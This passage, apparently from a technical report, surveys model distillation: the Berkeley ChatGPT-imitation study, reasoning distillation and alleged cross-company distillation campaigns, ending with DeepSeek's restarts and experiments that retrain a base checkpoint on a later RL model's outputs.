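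### Copies of ChatGPT

The researchers, all at the University of California, Berkeley, started with three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They gathered text that ChatGPT had written for other people, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on a website, and used SFT to train the models on up to 150 million tokens of it. About 70 paid raters then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

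Tests with fixed answers gave the opposite result. The students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (a set of short factual questions). Training on more of ChatGPT's text did not improve their scores, but starting from a larger base model did.

The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time before this training and 81 per cent after it. ChatGPT used a list again in 83 per cent of its own second answers to these prompts, so the recovered share for lists is 0.97. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. One prompt asked how one kind of RL method improves on an older one. ChatGPT and the best student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly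 correct and the student's was completely wrong.

Raters who don't know the subject will often miss such errors. Gudibande and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends as those of the human raters. A developer who has retrained M0 and wants to know how much of M1's capability it has recovered therefore shouldn't rely on general impressions of its answers, whether from people or models.

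Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Fine-tuning on facts the student didn't learn in pretraining may even do harm. Suppose the teacher correctly names the mayor of a small town that was absent from the student's pretraining data. Training on the answer teaches the student one name, but also teaches it to give names confidently when it lacks the information.

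Reasoning distillation has since shown that this critique was right about the importance of the base model but too pessimistic about what a good one can learn from a small amount of text. Gudibande and colleagues listed problem solving and coding among the abilities that imitation fails to pass on, and argued that closing the gap would take either an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model. *LIMO* raised its student's score on AIME 2024 by 47 points with only 800 examples. If those examples were about as long as R1's traces, they came to some 7 million tokens, a twentieth of the largest ChatGPT set. The student was a much stronger model than LLaMA, and its examples contained worked reasoning instead of chat and covered the kind of problem in the test.

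It also described the teacher as a rough upper limit for the student, which phi-4 and other students trained on filtered or varied data have since passed. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for some of this, noting that they had tried only SFT and simple data collection, and that RL or better data selection might do more. They also noted that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would have exaggerated the gap.

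The finding about factual knowledge has held up better. DeepSeek's smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics but not on science questions, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. This gap in recall matters less after a revert than it did for LLaMA, because M0 and M1 share their pretraining. It would matter if M1 had later trained on new documents, such as a year of recent news. M1's conversations would mention only some of the facts in those documents, so the developer would do better to train M0 on the documents themselves.

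### Skills missing from the corpus

A generated corpus can only give a student practice in what its teacher did in the saved outputs. Gudibande and colleagues measured how much this matters by having ChatGPT write a second, much narrower training set of 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. They compared students trained on this set with students trained on the general conversations.

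| Base model | Before training | After general conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

For the larger model, the recovered share is 0.64 with the targeted examples and −0.45 with the conversations, although ChatGPT wrote the answers in both sets and the conversations contain far more text.

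The targeted students probably did not learn many new facts, since 6,000 answers can hardly include most of the facts the test asks for. They more likely learned to answer short questions briefly, using what they already knew. The conversations taught students to write long, helpful replies, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to a conflict between that style and the test. A corpus can therefore fail to cover a skill because of its form as well as its subject.

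C records what the developer used M1 for. If that was mostly programming and grading, C will contain little evidence of M1's other skills, such as summarizing long contracts. M0 won't recover those skills from C unless practice in another field happens to help. The developer can spot likely gaps early by sorting C by type of task, since the recovered share will probably be low or even negative for rare types.

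### Students that are too small

Epoch AI uses DeepSeek's student models to show that distillation gets harder as the student shrinks. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scores only 10 points below the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, but 44 points below it on AIME 2024. Epoch AI's author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could acquire the same broad set of abilities.

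Smaller models also have less knowledge before distillation starts, so the comparison doesn't separate a student's capacity to learn from its starting knowledge. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so it does a similar amount of computation per token to its 32-billion-parameter student, but it has about 20 times as many weights for storing facts. The student trails R1 by 3 points on MATH-500 and by 9 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that storage is part of the problem.

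People judging by overall impression can miss this kind of shortfall. Epoch AI reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. The Berkeley raters also saw little difference between a student and its teacher.

M0 is as large as M1, so after a revert this cause of shortfall should matter only if the developer uses C to train a smaller, cheaper product.

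### Steps the student cannot follow

A correct solution may be a poor lesson if it skips steps the student needs. A strong mathematician can follow "By symmetry, x = y", but a beginner who doesn't see the symmetry can copy the sentence without being able to build on it.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a measure called prefix recovery. The student is given the first quarter, half or three quarters of a solution with a verified answer, and tries to finish it four times from each point. Prefix recovery is the proportion of these twelve attempts that reach the right answer. A student that succeeds once from the first point, twice from the second and four times from the third scores 7/12, or 58 per cent.

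The researchers used the same 1,000 solutions with three Qwen3 models. They divided the solutions into a fragile half, which was hard for the smallest model to continue, and a robust half.

| Student | All solutions | Fragile half | Robust half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4 billion | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

The fragile half was defined by the smallest model's difficulties, so some of the improvement there may be regression to the mean. The average over all solutions doesn't have that problem, and it rises by 21 points. The measure also includes no attempts from scratch, so a high figure may mean that the student can use the solution or that it could have solved the problem alone.

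Li, Guo and colleagues then trained each student to match the probabilities of the next larger model by minimizing the reverse KL. The smallest student gained 4.3 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and 3.7 on HumanEval. The 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing on OlympiadBench and 1.8 points on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that a teacher's probabilities help most when the student has trouble with the teacher's written steps. The pattern is plausible but rests on small numbers. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the smallest student solved six more problems and the 4-billion-parameter student solved three more.

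Earlier work suggests the same thing. Li, Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 finding, by a different Li and colleagues, that small models struggle to learn from some of the traces that stronger reasoners write. This is related to the scaling law's result that a teacher that is too strong can produce a worse student, but here the difficulty comes from particular solutions, and researchers can look for it before training.

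The alternative is to fit the solutions to the student. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, tried this on questions whose answers require facts from several supplied passages. Their method works as follows:

1. The student, Qwen3-8B, attempts each question four times, and the system keeps its best attempt.
2. A second model rewrites the attempt, checking it against the passages. It receives the correct answer only if the student got the question wrong.
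3. An untrained copy of the student reads the question, the passages and each version of the reasoning, then gives an answer. The system discards versions that don't lead it to the right one.
4. From the versions that remain, the system picks the one after which the copy gives the correct answer the highest probability. The student then trains on that version.

The researchers took all their training questions from one benchmark, MuSiQue, and tested the student on it and three others. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

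| Training of Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Rewritten and selected attempts | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training on bare answers raised the MuSiQue score by 22 points, compared with 24 for the full method, but it lowered the score on every other test. The score on QuALITY, which tests reading of long texts, fell by 10 points, much too large a drop to be noise. The student may have learned what MuSiQue's answers usually look like instead of how to find them. A developer who tested it only on MuSiQue would have concluded that including reasoning in the training data added almost nothing.

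The full method did best on all four tests, but the comparison doesn't show that the fit to the student was responsible, because the rewriting model also added good reasoning of its own and the training gave extra weight to the final answer. Another method that rewrites the student's attempts reached 57.9 on MuSiQue and 63.3 on 2Wiki, so much of the gain seems to come from rewriting in general.

M1 is derived from M0, so it should write in steps that M0 can mostly follow, unless long RL has made its reasoning terse or strange. The developer can check this by measuring M0's prefix recovery on a sample of C, which takes twelve partial solutions per problem and no training. The developer can then consider rewriting the solutions that M0 can never finish, even when given the first three quarters.

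### Mistakes that build up

On a long task, a student can match its teacher at almost every step and still fail most of the time. Suppose a task has n steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p^n. In this example, p is 0.95 for M0, 0.99 for the retrained M0 and 0.999 for M1.

| Steps in the task | M0 | Retrained M0 | M1 | Recovered share |
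|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Every row uses the same retrained model. A developer who tested it on short problems would report a recovered share of about 0.8, but that figure would be badly wrong for jobs that take hundreds of steps.

Whether a student's mistakes build up like this depends on whether it can recover from them. Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance at each step of doing something its teacher never would. If it returns to the teacher's path immediately, it spends an average of one step off the path in a 100-step task. If it can never return, it spends about 37. Training only on the teacher's successful work leaves the student nearer to the second case. Real agents fall somewhere between the two. A programming agent, for example, can run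 the tests, see that they fail and try again.

Direct measurements of the gap between students and teachers are scarce. The most useful experiment would be to train an agent by SFT alone and compare it with its teacher on tasks of increasing length, but no such comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026.

DeepSeek's results provide some indirect evidence. If an AIME problem were k MATH-500 problems in a row, all of which had to be solved correctly, a model that solves a fraction m of MATH-500 would solve m^k of AIME. The smallest student solves 0.839 of MATH-500, and 0.839^7 is 0.29, which is its actual AIME score. For R1 and all six students, the value of k that fits lies between about 5.5 and 8, so this crude calculation roughly explains why a modest deficit on MATH-500 goes with a large one on AIME. But AIME problems are also harder at each step, and that alone could produce the same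 pattern.

The usual remedy is to train the student on its own attempts, through RL or on-policy distillation. Epoch AI therefore doubts that distillation alone can explain any model that reasons well in a wide range of environments.

### What rival developers allege

If Anthropic's accusations are accurate, companies have been trying to distil each other's models on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a letter to two US senators in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a still larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

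| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, use and coordination of tools |
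| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it attributed the first three campaigns with high confidence from account and network data. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, MiniMax clearly thought a better teacher was worth having, though we can't tell from this how much it gained.

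OpenAI made a similar complaint in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the same committee, dates the letter to 12 February 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of trying to "free-ride" on its investments. The Tech Portal does not report how many exchanges involved OpenAI's models. OpenAI had already said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on OpenAI's data without permission.

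Toner (2026) gave a more restrained account in testimony to the US Senate. She described the conduct as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual matter, and said that Anthropic had "judged" the 16 million interactions "to be distillation attempts". No outsider has been able to check that judgement, because only Anthropic holds the logs.

The accused firms have said little in public. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, says that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who does not speak for Alibaba. He called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology. In its paper on R1, which predates Anthropic's accusation, DeepSeek denied deliberately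 adding answers by OpenAI's models to the pretraining data.

The best evidence from outside the American companies comes from Reuters. In November 2026 the agency reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports. They show that training on American models' output has spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The examples are quite open about it:

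- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- Alibaba's own researchers described in 2025 how they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate programming agents.

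These projects are small and mostly narrow, and their teachers were older models. They confirm that the practice is widespread, but do not show whether it explains the strength of China's best models. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to distil American models. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft.

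### What a count of exchanges leaves out

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, made the most widely used estimate of the volume in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of it from MiniMax and Moonshot. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its six students on about 4.3 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the February total could meaningfully improve a model's training after pretraining, but he calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact".

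A large number of exchanges with a teacher can have little effect on the student. The developer may throw most of the answers away, or use the teacher only to clean up data it already had. In agentic work, much of each exchange may be files and tool output that the model only reads. Good answers from a strong teacher also sometimes make a student worse, which Lambert says researchers have seen many times.

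A small amount of teacher data can also have a large effect. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to its next model. That is a reasonable guess, since DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, but the number alone doesn't establish it. In *s1*, a thousand traces were enough to transform a 32-billion-parameter student. Some of DeepSeek's alleged exchanges were grades, and a reward model trained on a few thousand grades can score millions of later rollouts.

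Interpreting a count requires knowing how many of the answers the company trained on, at what stage, and how good its model already was at the same tasks.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, naming engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. All of them have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, supports restrictions on advanced chip sales to China and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

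CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, infers a large effect from the companies' behaviour. Firms in a fiercely competitive market have put a lot of effort into distillation campaigns, and it would be a "remarkable strategic error" if they got nothing for it. This is a fair argument that they gain something, but a weaker one that they gain a great deal. Using another company's model costs much less than buying a cluster of processors, as Lambert points out, so a modest improvement would justify the expense.

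Lambert is doubtful mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale RL, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Most of the computation in RL goes into generating those attempts, and another company's model can't supply them. In a later article, *How distillation is used today*, published as natolambert, he writes that answers from a frontier model are most useful when a developer moves into a field where its own model is weak, because they provide a first set of SFT examples. The developer then goes through a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running RL. He adds that as RL has grown, distillation contributes less to the final performance. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, similarly regards distilled data as a very efficient way to start a model reasoning but "far from being the primary driver of progress" in China.

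CNAS also describes how that first distillation step could matter more than its size suggests. RL needs occasional successes to build on, and a few thousand distilled examples may provide them. RL would then produce nearly all of the measured improvement, but it might have cost far too much to run without those examples. RL's share of the final score therefore isn't a measure of how much the model would have lost without distillation.

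It would have lost less if another teacher could have provided the same start. natolambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that most open SFT projects have struggled to use the strongest ones. Likewise, in the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1. Since anyone can use good open models, cutting a Chinese developer off from Claude and GPT might slow it only in fields where those two are far ahead, such as long agentic tasks in early 2026.

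Judging by DeepSeek's student models, Epoch AI estimates that distillation can have the same effect as increasing pretraining computation several times over on GPQA-Diamond, and hundreds of times or more on MATH-500. These figures differ too much for either to be a safe guide to general ability. Olmo 3, trained partly on distilled data, beat comparable open models while using a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on distillation's benefit because other methods also contributed. Its "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by several times without closing it.

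Converging benchmark scores aren't enough to establish whether distillation is responsible. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could cause this if programming is easier to extract, but it could also happen because companies with limited computing power concentrate on what customers pay for.

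The same difficulty affects claims that students match or surpass their teachers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models built by unauthorized distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Even if he is right, GLM 5.1's strength in that one field could come from its developer's own RL as easily as from a teacher.

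According to CNAS, training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, would settle the question. Outsiders lack the starting model, the rest of its training data and the distilled data, and at full scale the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that reverts its own model already has the starting checkpoint and the generated corpus, so it can run the comparison on a smaller scale before deciding what to do with the corpus.

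## Retraining an earlier checkpoint on a later model's outputs

Several groups have trained an earlier checkpoint on a later model's outputs, usually to save compute or to get a tidier model. Some of them published scores for the starting checkpoint, the later model and the retrained one, which is enough to calculate the recovered share. That share mostly falls between 0.7 and 1.1 in mathematics and logic puzzles.

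### DeepSeek's two restarts

The largest published case is DeepSeek's own reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company went back to its base model twice while making it:

1. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base by RL alone, which produced R1-Zero.
2. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up traces by R1-Zero. The result was a checkpoint called Dev1.
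3. RL turned Dev1 into Dev2.
4. Dev2 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 general examples, returned to V3-Base again and fine-tuned it on the whole set. The result was Dev3.
5. A final stage of RL, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, turned Dev3 into R1.

In the fourth step, Dev2 corresponds to M1 and V3-Base to M0. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of how R1 reasons, also describes this step as starting again from the base model.

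DeepSeek tested every stage. In the table, Aider-Polyglot measures code editing, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AlpacaEval uses a model to judge answers to general requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
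| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

V3-Base solved 15.6 per cent of AIME 2024 at the start of R1-Zero's training, and RL added 62.3 points. The first restart recovered 43.4 of those points, about 70 per cent, from only a few thousand examples. DeepSeek attributes the loss in reasoning to the small size of that set.

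Dev3, the second restart, gained 62.5 points to Dev2's 58.4, a share of 1.07. Even if V3-Base had started at 39.2, the score of the finished chatbot DeepSeek-V3, the share would rise only to 1.12. Dev3's lead is little more than one AIME problem, so it is safer to call the two equal. Their scores were also within about a point of each other on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek therefore lost almost no reasoning performance by going back to the base model.

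The final RL stage raised the AIME score by only 1.7 points, so 97 per cent of R1's AIME gain over V3-Base was present before that stage began. Its largest effect was on AlpacaEval, which rose by 25.5 points. Someone who saw only the scores of V3-Base and R1 could easily have credited the final RL stage with mathematical ability that SFT had already restored.

The comparison leaves a lot uncontrolled. The 200,000 general examples did not come from Dev2, and they included software engineering work, which probably explains most of the jump on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek also used new problems, had DeepSeek-V3 check some of the answers, and threw out the wrong ones. DeepSeek did not report training V3-Base on an equal amount of text from another reasoning model. The share of 1.07 therefore measures the total recovery, and how much of that was due to Dev2 is unknown.

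Retraining probably took little compute compared with R1-Zero's RL, which used about 101,000 GPU hours. Preparing the SFT data took 5,000. DeepSeek doesn't give a separate figure for the SFT itself, but three passes over 4.3 billion tokens, with 37 billion active weights, come to about 3 × 10²¹ operations. At a sustained 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, that would take about 2,000 GPU hours.

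DeepSeek also gave its ordinary chatbot some of this skill by including data from an R1-series model in DeepSeek-V3's post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares versions of an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, trained with and without such data. The data raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and its LiveCodeBench score from 31.1 to 37.4. The comparison includes no score for the teacher. If the teacher was as good as the finished R1, which scored 97.3 on MATH-500, the share of the gap closed would be 0.38, and a weaker teacher would make it higher. R1 was also not built from V2.5. V2.5's answers on MATH-500 still averaged only 1,510 tokens with the data, so it had little room to reason the way R1 does.

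DeepSeek-V3 in turn supplied many of the general examples for R1, so the two models influenced each other.

According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni use a similar method, in which they train specialists and then distil them back into a general model.

### Earlier methods that start again

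Restarting training to learn from a finished model's outputs predates reasoning models. In 2018, "Born-Again Neural Networks" trained a network, then trained a new one of the same design to match its outputs. The second network often did slightly better than the first, which shows that a student can equal a teacher of its own size. Because the second network started from random weights, the result doesn't show what a shared starting point contributes.

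STaR, from 2022, is closer to reverting to an earlier checkpoint. A language model writes solutions with their reasoning, a checker keeps those with the right answer, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on them. The fine-tuned model then writes the next set of solutions, and training starts again from the original weights. ReST-EM, from 2023, follows the same cycle of sampling, filtering and restarting from the original weights.

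Each round of these methods discards the model and keeps the data it generated. If the third model is better than the second, the improvement must have come through the data, because both models started from the same weights and nothing else passed between them. These methods usually restart from the earlier checkpoint because repeatedly fine-tuning the same weights tends to overfit them to the generated text.

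### Distilling an RL-trained model into its own base

In a cleaner experiment in 2025, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by RL, then used the result as the teacher for on-policy distillation into the same base model. The teacher had reached its final AIME score after about 70 RL updates. The distilled model matched that score in fewer than ten, a recovered share of about 1. The company estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall, because it also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches.

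The teacher was available throughout, so the experiment shows how quickly M0 could catch up with M1 if someone had kept M1's weights. It doesn't test how close M0 could get using stored text alone.

In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) used only text. They worked with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on several hundred DeepSeek-R1 traces and then trained by RL on 10,000 puzzles. They had it solve 1,000 of those puzzles and trained the original base model on the solutions, a method they call re-distillation.

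| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1.0% |
| The same, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 17.0% |
| The same, trained on the RL-trained model's solutions | 78.8% |
| The RL-trained model | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.8% |

The base model recovered 77.8 of 81 points, or 96%. With a higher limit on answer length, it reached 82.0, matching its teacher's published score.

DeepSeek-R1 was much better at the puzzles than the RL-trained model, but the student trained on its outputs improved far less, even though that student also had the longer limit. This is the strongest published evidence that a model learns more from a later version of itself than from an unrelated model, but it isn't proof, because the two teachers differ in other ways. The small RL-trained model had been trained on exactly these puzzles, with a penalty for overlong answers. R1's traces are often very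 long, and Chen and colleagues suspect that students trained on them reach the length limit before they answer. R1 also contributed to the RL-trained model, whose training began with R1's traces.

On MATH-500, the base model rose from 23.8 to 54.4 per cent after training on only 496 solutions by an RL-trained version of itself. The teacher was a checkpoint taken after 50 steps, for which there is no exact score. The same run scored 55.4 after 100 steps, and if the teacher had matched that, the student would have recovered 97 per cent of its gain over the base model. Training on 50,000 other distilled examples brought the base model only to 27.8. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scores 55.0, so the base model can evidently reach the mid-fifties without this teacher.

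### Training on the archive of an RL run

In the experiment most like reverting to an earlier checkpoint, Sheng, Gu and colleagues saved every rollout from an RL run, then went back to the base model and trained it on those rollouts (*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, November 2026). The main run used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and lasted 1,000 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics problems, for a total of about 4.1 million rollouts.

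The obvious way to use such an archive, repeating the original RL updates with the stored rollouts and rewards, failed. The student's accuracy rose at first, then fell almost to zero within 100 steps. Correcting for the difference between the student and the model that generated the rollouts delayed the drop until about step 600.

The cause is the way RL treats wrong answers. It usually gives each rollout a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If a quarter of the attempts are right, the right ones get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. In live training, a model that has become less likely to write a wrong answer also stops producing it, and the penalty ends. In a replay, the file keeps supplying wrong answers, and training can push their probability down without limit. Sheng and colleagues show that, on average, the replayed update increases

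−KL(correct stored answers ‖ student) + KL(all stored answers ‖ student)

The first term moves the student toward the correct answers, and the second pushes it away from the model that wrote them. The second term has no effect while the two models are identical, but any small difference between them tends to grow.

SFT on the same rollouts reduces the divergence that the second term increases, so it corrects small differences. Sheng and colleagues made one SFT update on each batch in the original order, using all the rollouts, right and wrong, and ignoring the rewards. The student followed the RL model's whole learning curve on four tests, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. They also trained the base model on only the last batch, repeating it up to 500 times.

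Sheng and colleagues report the size of the gap between each student and the final RL model, averaged over several numbers of attempts per problem, but not which scored higher. Treating every gap as a shortfall by the student gives a minimum for the share of the RL model's gain that the student recovered, provided that the RL model beat the base model throughout.

| Test | Base model's gap to the RL model | Minimum share, whole archive | Minimum share, end of archive |
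|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 points | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.2 points | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Knights and Knaves | 71.9 points | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GSM8K | 22.6 points | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The GSM8K row, which covers school arithmetic problems, comes from a much smaller model with 360 million parameters. That row uses the last 50 batches because one batch recovered only about 0.77 of the gain. The other rows use a single batch, a thousandth of the archive. The AIME shares are the least reliable because the gap is small.

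The order of training mattered a great deal. When Sheng and colleagues trained the student on the archive in reverse order, its MATH-500 score rose from 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as it reached the early batches. Shuffling the batches gave a result in between. A developer who trains M0 on the entire log of M1's RL, without regard to date, would therefore recover less than one who used only the last part.

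Training the base model on 16 rollouts picked at random from the last batch raised its MATH-500 score from 57.4 to about 67.6 per cent. The RL model scored 70.8 per cent, so those 16 rollouts recovered about 76 per cent of its gain over the base model. Recovering the rest took about 2,000 rollouts.

Sheng and colleagues trained another copy of the base model by RL on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles alone. It reached 67.4 per cent on MATH-500, which is three quarters of the gain that training on mathematics produced. Much of that gain must consist of general habits, such as working in steps and finishing with a clear answer, which almost any competent teacher could supply. The 16 rollouts therefore need not contain most of what the model had learned about mathematics.

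A developer can also combine two models by training on their archived outputs instead of merging their weights. Sheng and colleagues trained one base model by alternating between the last batch from the mathematics run and the last batch from the puzzle run. The resulting model matched the mathematics specialist's average of 46.4 per cent over six tests and solved 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 69.7 per cent for the puzzle specialist. Averaging the two specialists' weights gave 45.4 per cent on mathematics and 30.2 per cent on puzzles, while the best merging method gave 46.1 and 64.1 per cent.

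These results are striking, but the conditions were favourable. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the language tasks all had answers that a program could check. The archive was complete and contained problems of the kind the model had practised. In practice, the corpus would be patchier and M1 would have learned more than one or two skills. Sheng and colleagues also did not train the base model on another model's solutions to the same problems, so their experiment doesn't show how much the results depended on M1 in particular.

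*ROSS* (2026) also trains on the stored rollouts of an RL run, but it starts from the final checkpoint and aims to improve it further. A gain would show that the model could still learn from those rollouts after RL, but not what retraining the base model on them would achieve.

### Why a shared starting point should help

M0 and M1 are the same size, so M0 could in principle learn to match M1 exactly if the generated corpus were unlimited. A smaller model can also benefit. Sheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rollouts, and it did about as well on MATH-500 and another mathematics test as a student distilled in the ordinary way from the final RL model.

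M1's text should also resemble M0's own. An SFT update is the sum of the changes that make each token in the text more likely. If the text comes from an unrelated source, many of those changes adjust M0's vocabulary, layout and tone, and only some improve its reasoning. M0 would already have produced most of the tokens in M1's text, so more of each update should go toward learning the differences that RL made.

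Chen and colleagues tried to measure this. They define a sample's effect as

effect = g_test · g_sample

where g_sample is the direction in which training on the sample moves the weights, and g_test is the direction that raises accuracy on the test problems. The product is large when the two directions agree. For the base model, solutions by its RL-trained descendant had about twice the effect of DeepSeek-R1's. The measure is only a linear approximation, and it failed to predict whether long or short solutions would work better, so it supports the explanation without settling it.

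RL also conveys remarkably little information. Chen and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward with a success rate of p carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, which is never more than one bit. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, about 5.3 million in all. Its correctness rewards therefore carried at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, whereas V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This counts only what the rewards added. It leaves out the content of the problems and everything the model already had. But it helps explain why a few thousand rollouts can restore the results of a long run, because they need to convey only which of M0's possible behaviours were worth repeating.

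### Eliciting a skill or installing one

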